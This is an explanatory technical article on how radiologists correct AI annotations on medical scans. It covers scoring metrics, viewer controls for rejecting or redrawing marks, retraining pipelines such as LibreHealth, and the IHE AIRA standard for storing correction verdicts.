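# How radiologists correct AI annotations and how the corrections retrain the model

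## What radiology AI marks on a scan and what a correction can change

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles. They increasingly read these images with artificial intelligence (AI) software. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised for sale. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026. Not all of these products mark scans. About a quarter of the full list are scanners and other imaging machines whose built-in AI may only clean up the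 picture.

The products discussed here mark scans using a model, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters fitted to examples during training. An AI annotation is anything the model adds to a scan, such as a label, box, outline, measurement or score. A correction is a recorded change that a radiologist makes to the AI annotations by rejecting, relabelling or redrawing one, or by adding a finding the model missed. In a correction loop, developers store these corrections, retrain the model on them and use the retrained model on new scans.

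### One chest CT, from scanner to report

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides a radiology examination into nine stages. Six come before interpretation: the doctor's order, approval and billing, scheduling, the choice of scan settings, the scan itself, and the assignment of the case to a radiologist. The last three are interpretation, the written report and follow-up. Radiologists correct AI annotations mostly during interpretation and reporting.

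When a doctor orders a chest CT, the scanner produces a stack of slices, each a grid of small cells. A cell is called a pixel in a flat image and a voxel in a 3D scan, where it also has depth. The scanner sends the slices as DICOM files to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores and displays scans. DICOM is the standard format for medical images and their annotations.

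A copy of the scan then goes to the AI software, on a hospital server or in the cloud. Some products act before anyone opens the scan. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a hospital where software moved scans with suspected pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lung) up the reading list. For scans that did show a clot, the mean time to a report fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. The flag that moves a scan up the list is an AI annotation that labels the whole scan.

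Other annotations mark a location in the image. Most of the annotations a radiologist sees are one of four kinds. The 0.87 in the table is a made-up example.

| AI annotation | On the chest CT | What a correction does |
|---|---|---|
| Label with a probability | "Nodule, 0.87" | Rejects the label or replaces it |
| Box | A frame around a suspected nodule | Moves or deletes the frame, or adds one around a missed nodule |
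| Outline (segmentation) | Every voxel that the model assigns to the nodule | Repaints the edge |
| Measurement | Long axis, 12.8 mm | Moves the ends of the measuring line |

The probability is the model's own estimate. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) notes that deep learning models, the many-layered networks behind most of these products, tend to be overconfident. A model that gives its labels a probability of 0.9 may be right much less often than nine times in ten.

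A single nodule usually carries several annotations at once. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) contains a worked example for a chest CT. IHE, short for Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, writes specifications that let hospital systems from different makers exchange data. In its example the patient as a whole gets a score of 4A on Lung-RADS, a scale of how suspicious lung nodules look. The first nodule, in the left lung, gets a 3. The record describes it as solid, round and smooth-edged, with a centre point, an outline, a long axis of 12.8 mm, a short axis of 9.2 mm and a volume of 473 cubic millimetres. (It also gives a mean diameter of 11.5 mm, although 12.8 and 9.2 average 11.0. The numbers illustrate a file format and describe no real patient.)

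The example attributes the outline, the nodule's measurements and the overall score to differently named algorithms, each with its own version number. If a radiologist redraws the outline, the stored volume and perhaps the score will be wrong unless they are recalculated. The new outline can help retrain the algorithm that drew the old one, but it is of little direct use for retraining the algorithm that found the nodule.

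The software writes its results as separate DICOM objects that refer to the original slices, and the PACS stores them with the scan. The viewer lays them over the images, so a radiologist can hide or replace a mark without changing the scan. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows* that the results must be available by the time the radiologist reads the case.

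The report comes last, and the patient's doctor acts on it. Under the IHE specification, the radiologist decides which AI results enter the report, in whole or in part. A radiologist who thinks a mark is wrong can therefore leave it out without recording the disagreement, in which case no correction exists. IHE called capturing such feedback "really important" but left it outside the scope of its 2022 specification. In 2025 it published a separate supplement, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*.

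### How to score the marks

Sensitivity is the share of real findings that a model marks, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the model's marks that are real findings. Suppose a model searches 500 chest CTs that contain 100 nodules in total. It places 120 marks, of which 90 are on real nodules. Its sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and its PPV is 90/120, or 75%.

PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a second hospital runs the same model on another 500 scans with only 10 nodules among them, the model finds 9 at the same sensitivity. If it still places 30 false marks, its PPV drops to 9/39, about 23%. A radiologist there would reject about three marks out of four and might well think it a worse product, even though the model has not changed.

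Most products show only the marks whose probability exceeds some threshold. A lower threshold shows more real nodules but also more false marks, so sensitivity usually rises and PPV falls. If the radiologist has judged every mark, the rejected marks are enough to estimate PPV. Estimating sensitivity also requires counting the 10 nodules that the model missed in the first 500 scans, which are recorded only if somebody notices and adds them.

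Outlines need a different measure, because an outline is rarely just right or wrong. The usual one is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap between two outlines to 1 for identical ones. For outlines A and B it is

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) / (voxels in A + voxels in B).

Suppose the AI outline of a nodule contains 900 voxels, the radiologist's corrected outline contains 1,000, and 855 voxels lie in both. Then Dice = 2 × 855 / (900 + 1,000) = 1,710 / 1,900 = 0.90. The model missed 145 voxels that the radiologist included and marked 45 that the radiologist excluded. Measured by voxel, its sensitivity is 855/1,000 = 0.855 and its PPV is 855/900 = 0.95. The Dice score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average weighted towards the lower value.

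Dice would be 0.90 whether those 190 disputed voxels formed a thin rim around the whole nodule, which hardly matters, or one missed bulge, which might change the diagnosis. The score also depends on the size of the structure. The same 190 voxels at the edge of an organ of 100,000 voxels would leave a Dice score above 0.999. Luo and colleagues therefore want evaluations to go beyond Dice to clinical measures, such as whether the cancer gets the right stage.

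### Three things a correction can change

Suppose the radiologist repaints the nodule, enlarging the marked region from 900 voxels to 1,000. The effect of this correction depends on the software behind the viewer. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a mathematical review of corrective outlining, distinguishes three outcomes that researchers often treat as the same.

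A correction may change only this scan's annotation. The new outline replaces the old one, which corrects the volume in the report, but the model's parameters don't change. This is true even of some tools that seem to respond intelligently. Segment Anything, a general-purpose outlining model, redraws its outline after every click, and the outline can improve with each one. But the clicks are only extra input, so the model starts the next patient's scan with the same parameters.

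Second, a correction can adapt the model to the current scan. BIFSeg, a method from 2018, takes a box and a few scribbles from the user and adjusts its network's parameters to fit that image. Its test with two clinical users measured the quality of the outline on the image being corrected, so the results don't show how the adjusted model would perform on the next patient.

A correction may instead feed a model that developers reuse on later patients. In the RootPainter3D study, one physician corrected outlines of 933 hearts on CT scans while a model kept training on the corrections. Radiologists' adjustments have also gone back into a model through LibreHealth, an open-source radiology information system. A system called MultiverSeg reuses corrections without new parameters by keeping finished pairs of image and outline and supplying them to the model as context for the next image. A system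 belongs to this group if a correction on one patient's scan affects the annotations on another's.

The tool that helps people draw more accurate outlines can give worse results on new images. Sporring cites an experiment in which five people used two tools to outline organoids, small lab-grown clusters of cells, in microscope images. Both tools took about 0.7 seconds per object. The finished outlines scored 0.72 for segmentation accuracy with the first tool and 0.76 with the second. On separate test images, the first tool scored 0.51 and the second 0.42. The study was small, with only five people and one kind of image, and its results may not carry over from microscopy to radiology.

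An editable interface does not show that the model learns from corrections. The brush, the eraser and the accept button can look the same in all three cases. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about "physician-in-the-loop" AI, which at a minimum means that physicians check the output and change it where necessary, although the phrase suggests that they also teach the model. To find out whether a product learns from its users, a hospital would have to ask where the corrections go and whether a later version of the model trained on them. Testing whether that version is any better requires a held-out test set, a group of cases kept out of training and case selection and used only to measure performance.

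### Before release and after release

Corrections arise in two settings, and the same correction can have different effects in each. González and colleagues describe five steps that bring a product into clinical use, using as their example a model that detects pulmonary embolism on chest CT. Experts collect and annotate scans, engineers train a model on part of them, the team evaluates it, a regulator or other authorised body approves it, and hospitals start to use it.

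In the first setting, before release, people correct AI annotations to build the dataset. A preliminary model drafts the labels or outlines and experts fix them, which usually takes less effort than starting from a blank scan. Luo and colleagues cite case studies in which experts labelled around 10% of a dataset by hand, then only had to review the model's proposals for the rest. Because no patient is waiting for the result, the team can have several radiologists mark the same scan and settle their differences. It can also choose which scans are worth the effort. Either the model selects them (active learning) or a person does, with the model's learning in mind (machine teaching).

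After release, radiologists correct the AI's annotations while diagnosing real patients, and they have little time to spare. Two observational studies cited by Luo and colleagues found that radiologists in the reading room already spent 37.1% and 43.8% of their time on tasks other than interpreting images. Current payment schemes also do not compensate them for labelling. Radiologists therefore have good reason to fix an error that would alter the report but leave a slightly loose outline as it is.

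A major advantage of these later corrections is that they come from the patients and scanners the product is used with. Images change when a hospital buys a new scanner, alters its settings or begins to see different patients, and a dataset collected before release contains none of these changes. González and colleagues stress how easily deep learning models fail when the images change.

In most products now in clinical use, a radiologist's correction does not change the model. The model is locked, meaning its parameters stay fixed during clinical use, so it marks the same scan the same way however many times radiologists correct it. The 2025 systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that most FDA-cleared radiology tools are locked, and that to update one, the developer must retrain the model, validate it and deploy it again. *From image biomarkers to treatment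 decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer, describes deployed medical AI in general the same way. *Who moved my scan?*, a 2025 article on early adopters of healthcare AI, reports that many systems have their ability to learn switched off at deployment so that the maker does not have to seek regulatory approval again.

The available counts are consistent with this, though none directly measures how many products in use are locked. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had a reported update with new data. The 2026 preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 870 distinct radiology devices on the FDA's list. Of these, 34 (about 4%) had a plan for later product changes that the agency had cleared in advance. Even those 34 may not learn during use, since a maker with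 such a plan can keep each version locked and retrain only between versions.

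## Designing the controls for hiding, rejecting, relabelling and redrawing AI marks

The developers of a locked model can still collect radiologists' corrections and train the next version on them. The viewer's buttons and drawing tools largely determine how useful those corrections are. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) describes three stages of maturity for hospital AI. At the first, radiologists can see AI results without creating new patient records. At the second, the software stores its results in the PACS. At the third, radiologists can edit the results, and developers periodically retrain the model on the edits. Five years later, Luo and colleagues knew of few, if any, commercial products designed to use active learning.

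### What a click can mean

If the software draws a box around a spot in the left lung and labels it "Nodule, 0.87", the quickest thing a radiologist can do is hide the box, which takes one click or keypress. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray software, and many of the radiologists wanted to switch marks on and off over the original image. In its 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body, also favours marks that a viewer can switch off. Some software instead sends the PACS a copy of the image with the marks burned in, and a trainee who has looked at that copy can no longer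 read the image without knowing what the software marked.

A radiologist who hides a box may think it is wrong, or may agree with it and want to see the tissue underneath. One radiologist told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that it was annoying when software produced a separate heatmap (a coloured overlay on suspicious areas) for every tiny finding, so people may well hide marks that are correct. A system that counted hiding as rejection could train the model to stop marking real nodules. Hide clicks are still worth logging, because if most users hide one kind of mark, the designers should probably display it differently.

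Accepting a mark takes one click, or none if the software counts every untouched mark as accepted. However, the radiologist may never have looked at an untouched mark. A deliberate click probably means that the radiologist agrees there is a nodule, but perhaps not that the box fits it well. Some acceptances are also mistakes. One of the radiologists in Thailand said that some doctors accept a wrong answer because they are afraid to argue with the AI.

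Radiologists can also accept or reject suggestions in the course of work they have to do anyway. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested this with report text instead of image marks. As the radiologist types, the model proposes the next words in light grey. Pressing Tab accepts them and typing on rejects them. Three radiologists each wrote 50 reports with this help, and on average they accepted 5.61 suggestions per report and rejected 4.21. Developers get about ten judgements per report this way without having to ask for them. But they can't tell from the log whether a radiologist who typed on thought the suggestion was false or just preferred other words.

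A reject button costs one click too, and its meaning is less clear than it seems. The radiologist may think that the spot is a blood vessel, that it is a nodule too small to matter, or that the box is in the wrong place. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, have figures on why people reject AI results. Their platform runs models inside hospitals and lets clinicians rate any result, and a negative rating opens a short questionnaire with fixed reasons. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 140 of the 638 ratings over 13 weeks were negative:

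| Reason for the negative rating | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong series of images or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Slow result | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

Retraining on corrected images would not resolve at least 38 of these complaints, the ones about text and delays. Without the questionnaire, the developers would have had 140 thumbs-down ratings with no reasons given. The AI experts in Thailand also thought a right-or-wrong signal gave too little information, and wanted to know the type of error and where in the body it was.

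Relabelling takes a little longer, since the radiologist must, for example, choose from a menu, but it pairs the model's wrong answer with the right one. The radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed complained of software that kept marking nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and bone artefacts as disease. A box relabelled from "nodule" to "nipple shadow" is a good training example because the model confuses these lookalikes. The new label may rest on information outside the image, since radiologists also use symptoms, earlier scans and blood tests. If a radiologist changes "tuberculosis" to "old scar" because of a scan from ten years ago, a model that receives only today's image cannot learn the real reason for the change and may learn a false one.

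Moving or redrawing a mark is usually the most laborious way to correct it. For outlines it is also the most informative, because it gives a correct label for every voxel, and Kadoury and colleagues rate a logged edit to an outline above an agree-or-disagree flag. *BAT-RM* (2026) measured this work in cervical cancer, where clinicians plan radiotherapy by outlining the tumour and nearby organs slice by slice. Starting from AI outlines, junior clinicians edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, seniors 0.9 and experts 0.4. Between 31% and 70% of cases needed no edit, depending on the reader's experience. The job still took 11.9 minutes per case in the fastest group and 29.4 in the slowest, presumably because clinicians must check every outline, including those that need no edit. Radiotherapy staff, unlike radiologists reading diagnostic scans, must do this work anyway, since the outlines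 determine where the radiation goes. Tools that redraw an outline from a few clicks reduce the labour.

The experts' figure may be low because they recognised when an outline was good enough, where juniors fussed over it, or because they checked less closely. The training data doesn't distinguish correct outlines from those that were only good enough. Small moves are also ambiguous, because a radiologist may drag a box aside just to see what is under it.

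To add a finding that the model missed, the radiologist has to draw and label a new mark without any prompt on the screen. Developers badly need these corrections, and missed findings were the most common complaint in Montreal. Radiologists do describe many of the missed findings in their reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software for pulmonary embolism, found that radiologists agreed with 97.2% of the AI's negative results and 84.1% of its positive ones. In the other 2.8% of negatives, the radiologist found a clot that the AI did not. Developers can find such cases by comparing reports with AI results, but a sentence in a report does not give them the clot's coordinates. They also have to check that the model was supposed to look for the added finding, because a nodule added to a clot detector's output is not a miss.

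### LibreHealth, from the viewer to a new version

*A general-purpose AI assistant embedded in an open-source radiology information system* (Purkayastha, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that connects several of these controls to a retraining service. It was built in LibreHealth, open-source software for managing a radiology department's orders, scheduling and reports. Radiologists can switch the AI annotations on and off, relabel them and adjust their boxes in OHIF, an open-source, browser-based viewer from the Open Health Imaging Foundation. PACS-AI uses a modified version of the same viewer. OHIF's layout seems to suit clinicians. In *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, 93% of 46 clinicians found another OHIF-based platform intuitive, often attributing this to its resemblance to an ordinary PACS workstation.

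For the demonstration, the team used CheXNet, a model that detects disease on chest X-rays. When a radiologist opens an X-ray, the viewer sends one request to the PACS for the image and any annotations that radiologists have saved, and another to the AI model service, a separate program, for the model's annotations. The viewer draws both sets of annotations as boxes in layers over the image and displays the model's version and status, such as "retraining".

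To get a new result, the viewer sends the service the image, encoded as text, and the name of a model. The service returns the coordinates and labels of the boxes, along with the model's name and status.

A radiologist who thinks a box is in the wrong place adjusts it on the screen. The viewer then sends the service a message called "model-update", which contains the following:

| Field | Content |
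|---|---|
| Annotation text | The label, such as "Nodule" |
| Image | The X-ray itself |
| Model and version | Which model to retrain, and which version of it |
| x1 to x4, y1 to y4 | The corners of the corrected box |

The plan is for the service to gather corrections from several radiologists before retraining the model on them as a batch. The new version then marks new scans. The design also includes a personal model for each radiologist and a way of merging these models.

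Some of these choices make the corrections more useful than plain edits. Keeping the AI's boxes and the radiologists' boxes in separate layers preserves the original mistake alongside its correction. The version number lets developers tell whether a correction concerns the current model or one they have replaced. Batching is a modest safeguard because one careless drag of a box does not affect the next patient.

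The message also has no field for a reason, and none to show that a box should be removed without a replacement. A radiologist who thinks there is no nodule has no corrected coordinates to send. Typing "no nodule" as the label might work, but Purkayastha and colleagues do not describe how the service would handle it. They also describe no message for hiding a box, which is a good omission because a hide click reveals so little.

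Purkayastha and colleagues demonstrate a working deployment of LibreHealth but report no measured gain in accuracy or trust. They do not say how many radiologists used the system or how many corrections those radiologists made, and they do not compare the model before and after retraining. They mention noticeable improvements from retraining on a few examples, but cite a separate experiment for them. They write that better assessments are possible but that studies with human readers need to verify this. Luo and colleagues, in their 2025 review in the American Journal of Roentgenology, nevertheless credit the system with "improved model performance".

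### How often to ask, and when

Designers also have to decide how often to ask radiologists to use the controls. One question per scan takes little effort and suits an annotation that labels the whole scan, such as an urgent flag. But if one of five boxes on a scan is wrong, a single thumbs-down does not show which one. Asking about each box does, but it takes more clicks. The radiologists in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study read about 31 chest X-rays a day. If each X-ray had three marks (an invented number), one question per X-ray would mean 31 clicks a day, and one per mark would mean 93. One of the AI experts objected to even a single extra click in a task that doctors do a hundred times. PACS-AI compromises by asking for one rating, and for a reason only when that rating is negative.

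Optional feedback leaves large gaps. The 638 ratings in Montreal covered 14.9% of the reports the models returned. Clinicians there reviewed flagged and disputed cases more often than cases where they agreed with the model, so Kadoury and colleagues warn against reading the 78.1% approval rate as accuracy. The ratings also come from a heart hospital, and radiologists may behave differently. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports 8,406 responses from 33 users in Moscow, and 79.2% of the responses agreed with the model. That averages about 255 responses per user, so some clinicians will give a lot of feedback.

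A hospital could require radiologists to say whether they agree with the AI on a small random sample of scans. This would give a fairer estimate of how often the model is wrong than voluntary ratings. Requiring an answer before any report can be signed would close the gaps in the feedback, but the quickest way past the question is to press "agree". It would also add more work, and the first standard in the Royal College of Radiologists draft is that AI must not add to radiologists' burden.

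Radiologists can judge a mark most easily while the scan is still open, but asking them about it then adds to the interruptions they already face. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites counts of one interruption every 4 to 12.1 minutes in business hours, and an average of 72 phone calls in a 12-hour night shift. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, interrupted radiologists took longer to finish because they were worse at remembering which areas they had already searched. A question about an AI mark may do less harm than a phone call because it is shorter and concerns the same image, but designers still have good reason to delay the question until the radiologist has finished searching.

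Some hospitals collect feedback on AI afterwards, outside the image viewer. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes using an online form and weekly meetings. In *State of the AI*, a hospital describes asking all users for feedback before an annual review. Users of a program that aligns PET scans with CT or MRI wanted it to handle more radioactive tracers. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that staff who evaluated AI fairly commonly compared its results with the radiology reports in retrospect. These methods work well for complaints about a product as a whole, but they are a poor source of corrected boxes because radiologists won't remember months later where the edge of a nodule was.

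For *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinical stakeholders about software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. They concluded that AI should be part of the safety checks staff already make, rather than something to verify separately. The same principle favours corrections that the report needs anyway. For example, a radiologist who fixes a wrong nodule diameter before it enters the report corrects the AI without having to answer an extra question.

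The value of a correction also depends on whether the radiologist saw the AI's marks before forming an opinion. Several of the radiologists in Thailand described reading the X-ray, reaching a preliminary diagnosis, consulting the AI and then going back to the X-ray. When they work in that order, their agreement with a mark is an independent second opinion. A radiologist who sees the mark first may follow it, so agreement is weaker evidence that the mark is right. The Royal College of Radiologists draft says trainees should read first so that they learn to find disease themselves. It also says the AI's results should be ready before anyone starts reading, so the viewing software needs to be able to hide them from trainees until they have done so.

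*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that the FDA requires readers to view the image alone before they use computer-aided detection, and that some researchers see drawbacks in this order. Earlier experiments indicated that readers benefit from using the marks interactively when cancers are rare, but none had directly compared the two ways of showing marks under that condition.

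Slow software sometimes delivers AI results after the radiologist has started or even finished reading the scan. In the pulmonary embolism study, which covered 148 radiologists, the median radiologist had already opened the scan in 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* (2026) reports a warning from Sergey Morozov, a consultant on radiology AI, that some results arrive only after the radiologist has finalised the report. Correcting those results means going back to a finished case.

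### Unpaid work and the fear of blame

Radiologists are not paid for labelling, so Luo and colleagues think hospitals may need to offer other incentives. They also cite evidence that frequent AI use can increase the risk of burnout, and recommend the kinds of feedback that radiologists can give fastest, such as gaze tracking, where software follows the radiologist's eyes to speed up outlining.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely with the help of a brain-bleed detector. Of 65 respondents, 22 agreed that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits, and only about one in ten said that it shortened their reading. Asking radiologists like these to explain each rejection would make every false alert take even longer.

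Radiologists can misjudge how much work a tool adds or saves. In the experiment by Pellegrini and colleagues, one radiologist's average writing time fell from 72 to 52 seconds per report, while another's rose from 134 to 147 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The second radiologist accepted only 41% of the suggestions, yet gave the tool 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed. Designers should therefore log time and clicks as well as hand out questionnaires.

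Radiologists might accept extra clicks if they saw the software improve as a result. One radiologist told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that software feels unreliable when it keeps misreading the same obvious things, and that being able to flag the mistakes would help. But even after a radiologist flags a mistake, such as a marked nipple shadow, the software will keep making it until the developers release a new version. The Royal College of Radiologists has asked for a single national monitoring system with a simple way for clinicians to flag errors and a "fast-paced feedback loop".

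Radiologists may also see a record of their disagreements with AI as a risk to themselves. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a session at the European Congress of Radiology on 5 March 2026 where some attendees worried that disagreeing with AI could count against a radiologist. If a radiologist rejects the box in the left lung and the spot later turns out to be cancer, a lawyer could point to the exact minute the radiologist rejected it.

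Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who heads the consultancy Hardian Health, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department consistently disagrees with the AI, he said, the AI has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist". This may reassure people about any single click, but it also confirms that managers could use the record to judge individuals. The outlier might be the best reader in the department, and somebody has to review the rejected marks to find out. Morozov insisted on such a review at the same session, when he described a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that aims to let radiologists reject AI results within the PACS.

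Leaving out the reject button would protect radiologists less than they might hope. If the PACS stores the AI's box and the signed report mentions no nodule, anyone who compares them can see the disagreement. A rejection with a reason, such as "vessel, unchanged since 2019", at least shows that the radiologist looked at the mark. Legal protection is limited for now. Under the Royal College of Radiologists draft, radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for the interpretation whether or not they used AI, and the college has separately called for a national deliberation on liability.

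Makers do not hear about errors if radiologists don't report them. Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports. Many are harmless, but he wants makers to collect them all. Carey reports him saying that the published data make radiology AI look incredibly safe because very few people publish reports of discrepancies, and that busy radiologists will not search the documentation for an email address. He wants makers to let them report issues as part of their normal work. According to DI Europe, he also warned that makers who fail to collect performance data after release risk losing the CE mark, which they need to sell in Europe.

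Hospitals can make correcting the AI less risky for their staff. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) recommends tracking how often AI and humans disagree, discussing AI errors in learning meetings, and letting staff practise overriding wrong results offline, away from real patients. A hospital could also remove names before it passes corrections to developers, who mainly need the image, the change and the model version. Developers then couldn't tell if one reader's corrections were unreliable, unless the hospital replaced each name with a code that only it could trace.

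## Recording each correction so that it can be used later

In LibreHealth, the viewer sends each corrected box to a retraining service built by the same team. A hospital that uses AI products from several makers needs to record corrections in a format that all its systems can read. The PACS is the obvious place to keep them because it already holds the scans and the AI annotations.

### The files behind the marks

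AI software can store its findings in a DICOM structured report, a data file separate from the report the radiologist writes. The file is a tree of coded entries, in which a lung nodule might be one branch, with its diameter, volume and margin attached. Each finding can have a unique identifier, so that another file can refer to that specific finding. A separate tracking identifier links records of the same nodule from one scan to the next.

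Outlines go into a DICOM segmentation object, which stores the pixels that belong to each structure as a numbered segment. The structured report can then refer to the outline of a nodule as segment 1, for example. If a radiologist rejects segment 1, the software also has to remove that reference, or the report will point to a rejected outline. Under IHE's *AI Results* specification, makers of AI software build every result from a few standard parts like these, so that a viewer does not need new software for each new algorithm.

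A radiologist can accept or reject findings one at a time only if each finding has its own identifier, and the DICOM standard does not always require one. Without identifiers, five nodules in one structured report count as a single result, and the radiologist has to accept or reject all five together. The same is true of findings in a PDF or burned into a copy of the image.

### Six statuses

AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA), which IHE published for trial implementation on 12 June 2025, specifies how to store a verdict on each AI result. The assessor may be a person or a program, and chooses from six statuses:

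| Status | Meaning | Does the result stay visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The assessor considers it correct | Yes |
| Modified | The assessor has changed it to make it correct | Yes, as changed |
| Added | The AI missed it and the assessor has entered it | Yes |
| Rejected | The assessor considers it incorrect | No |
| Unable to assess | The assessor has looked and still cannot tell | Not by default |
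| Unassessed | Nobody has assessed it | Not by default |

Results with any of the first three statuses also get a relevance code. "Clinically relevant" covers, for example, findings that the radiologist used in the report. The other code is for correct findings worth keeping only for quality checks. A radiologist can therefore confirm a tiny, harmless nodule without putting it in the report, which a plain accept button might not allow.

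### Three findings and a missed fourth

IHE illustrates AIRA with a structured report that contains three AI findings. The assessor accepts one, modifies one, rejects one and adds a fourth that the AI missed. The example does not specify the findings, so suppose that they are lung nodules. The radiologist accepts nodule A, shortens the long axis of nodule B from 12.8 to 11.5 mm, rejects C because it is a blood vessel, and adds D. The PACS then holds these three files, plus a short rejection note:

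| File | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI result | AI's entry | 12.8 mm | AI's entry | Absent |
| Replacement result | Copied entry | 11.5 mm | Absent | New entry |
| Assessment status object | Accepted | Modified | Rejected | Added |

The replacement result has the same format as the original. A and B keep their identifiers, so a program can match the old measurement of B to the new one. The assessment status object is a separate structured report that lists the four verdicts. Its entries for A, B and D point to the replacement, but its entry for C points to the original because only the original still contains C.

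The rejection note refers to the original file and makes the PACS hide it. A doctor who opens the scan later will see A, D and the corrected B. The original stays in the archive, and the hospital can give chosen users and programs access to it.

The note carries the code "Rejected for Quality Reasons", which could mislead developers. In this example, the note hides the AI's entry for A, which the radiologist accepted. AIRA even hides a structured report when the radiologist has accepted its only finding, because the software issues a new copy marked "verified". Developers who treated every hidden file as a mistake would train the model to reject good marks. They have to read the verdicts in the status object instead.

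They also need access to the hidden files. A program that queries the PACS as an ordinary viewer could read in the status object that the radiologist rejected C and modified B, but it could not retrieve the AI's entry for C or the AI's original measurement of B. Developers who have both the AI's outline and the radiologist's can also compute the Dice score between them.

### What AIRA leaves out

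AIRA standardises how a hospital stores verdicts, but not how radiologists reach them. IHE warns that without additional processes, "the usage of the assessment results for re-training AI models is limited". For example, a hospital could have a second radiologist check a sample of the rejections, or set a rule for how wrong an outline must be before a radiologist edits it.

AIRA records whether each assessment came from one person's review, several people's review, or an automated comparison with one person's report. Developers could use this to give more weight to assessments by several people. But AIRA doesn't specify how to settle conflicts between assessments.

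It also has no field for the reason behind a rejection, so the fact that C was a blood vessel is lost unless the hospital stores it elsewhere. The PACS-AI questionnaire records more of this kind of information. IHE has not decided whether to add severity levels, which it thinks might interest developers and regulators but would be of little use to doctors reading scans.

AIRA also does not cover the transfer of corrections from the hospital to the developer. Developers may want the scan, the AI's original result and the verdicts for individual cases, and IHE notes that the hospital would first have to anonymise all of them.

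AIRA was still at the trial stage in 2026. Kammerer (2025) traces it to a four-day test event in Trieste in 2024, where 15 people from nine organisations worked on connecting AI to radiology reporting and identified the need for a new specification. On 5 February 2026, IHE's radiology committee listed it for continued trial implementation, commenting "Too New". The older AI Results specification is not final either, although the committee's notes record tests by 13 vendors between 2022 and 2025. In August 2026, IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page still listed the June 2025 text of AIRA. These listings include no test results for AIRA and name no products that support it, so a hospital that wants to use it would need to ask the makers of its PACS, viewer and AI software whether their products support it.

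### What a training log also needs

Corrections are easier to interpret if the hospital also records the circumstances in which radiologists made them. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a general format called MedLog. Each time a model starts running, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal artefacts such as confidence scores, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The software can add to the record later, so it could include a radiologist's correction the same day and a biopsy result weeks afterwards. For large inputs such as scans, the log stores a reference instead of a copy.

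Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four projects, none of them in radiology. One was a warning system in an intensive care unit in Bern. The team found that the model's risk estimates fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. They could see this because the log linked the model's outputs to the age of its inputs. Staff would probably not have reported the pattern, since they couldn't see it at the bedside.

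AIRA answers some of the questions that developers would ask about a correction before training on it:

| Question | What AIRA stores |
|---|---|
| Which model version made the mark? | The maker, product and software version, if the AI's own file contains them |
| What was on the screen? | Nothing |
| Who corrected it? | The name and organisation of the person responsible |
| When? | One date and time for the whole file |
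| Did the radiologist actively agree? | "Accepted", whether or not anyone clicked |

AIRA allows the software version field to be empty if the AI's file does not give a version. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) is stricter for hospitals that send data to the American College of Radiology's registry of AI performance. It requires each result to include the model's name, the software version that processed the scan and the processing date. One version number for a whole product may still not be specific enough if one algorithm found the nodule and another outlined it.

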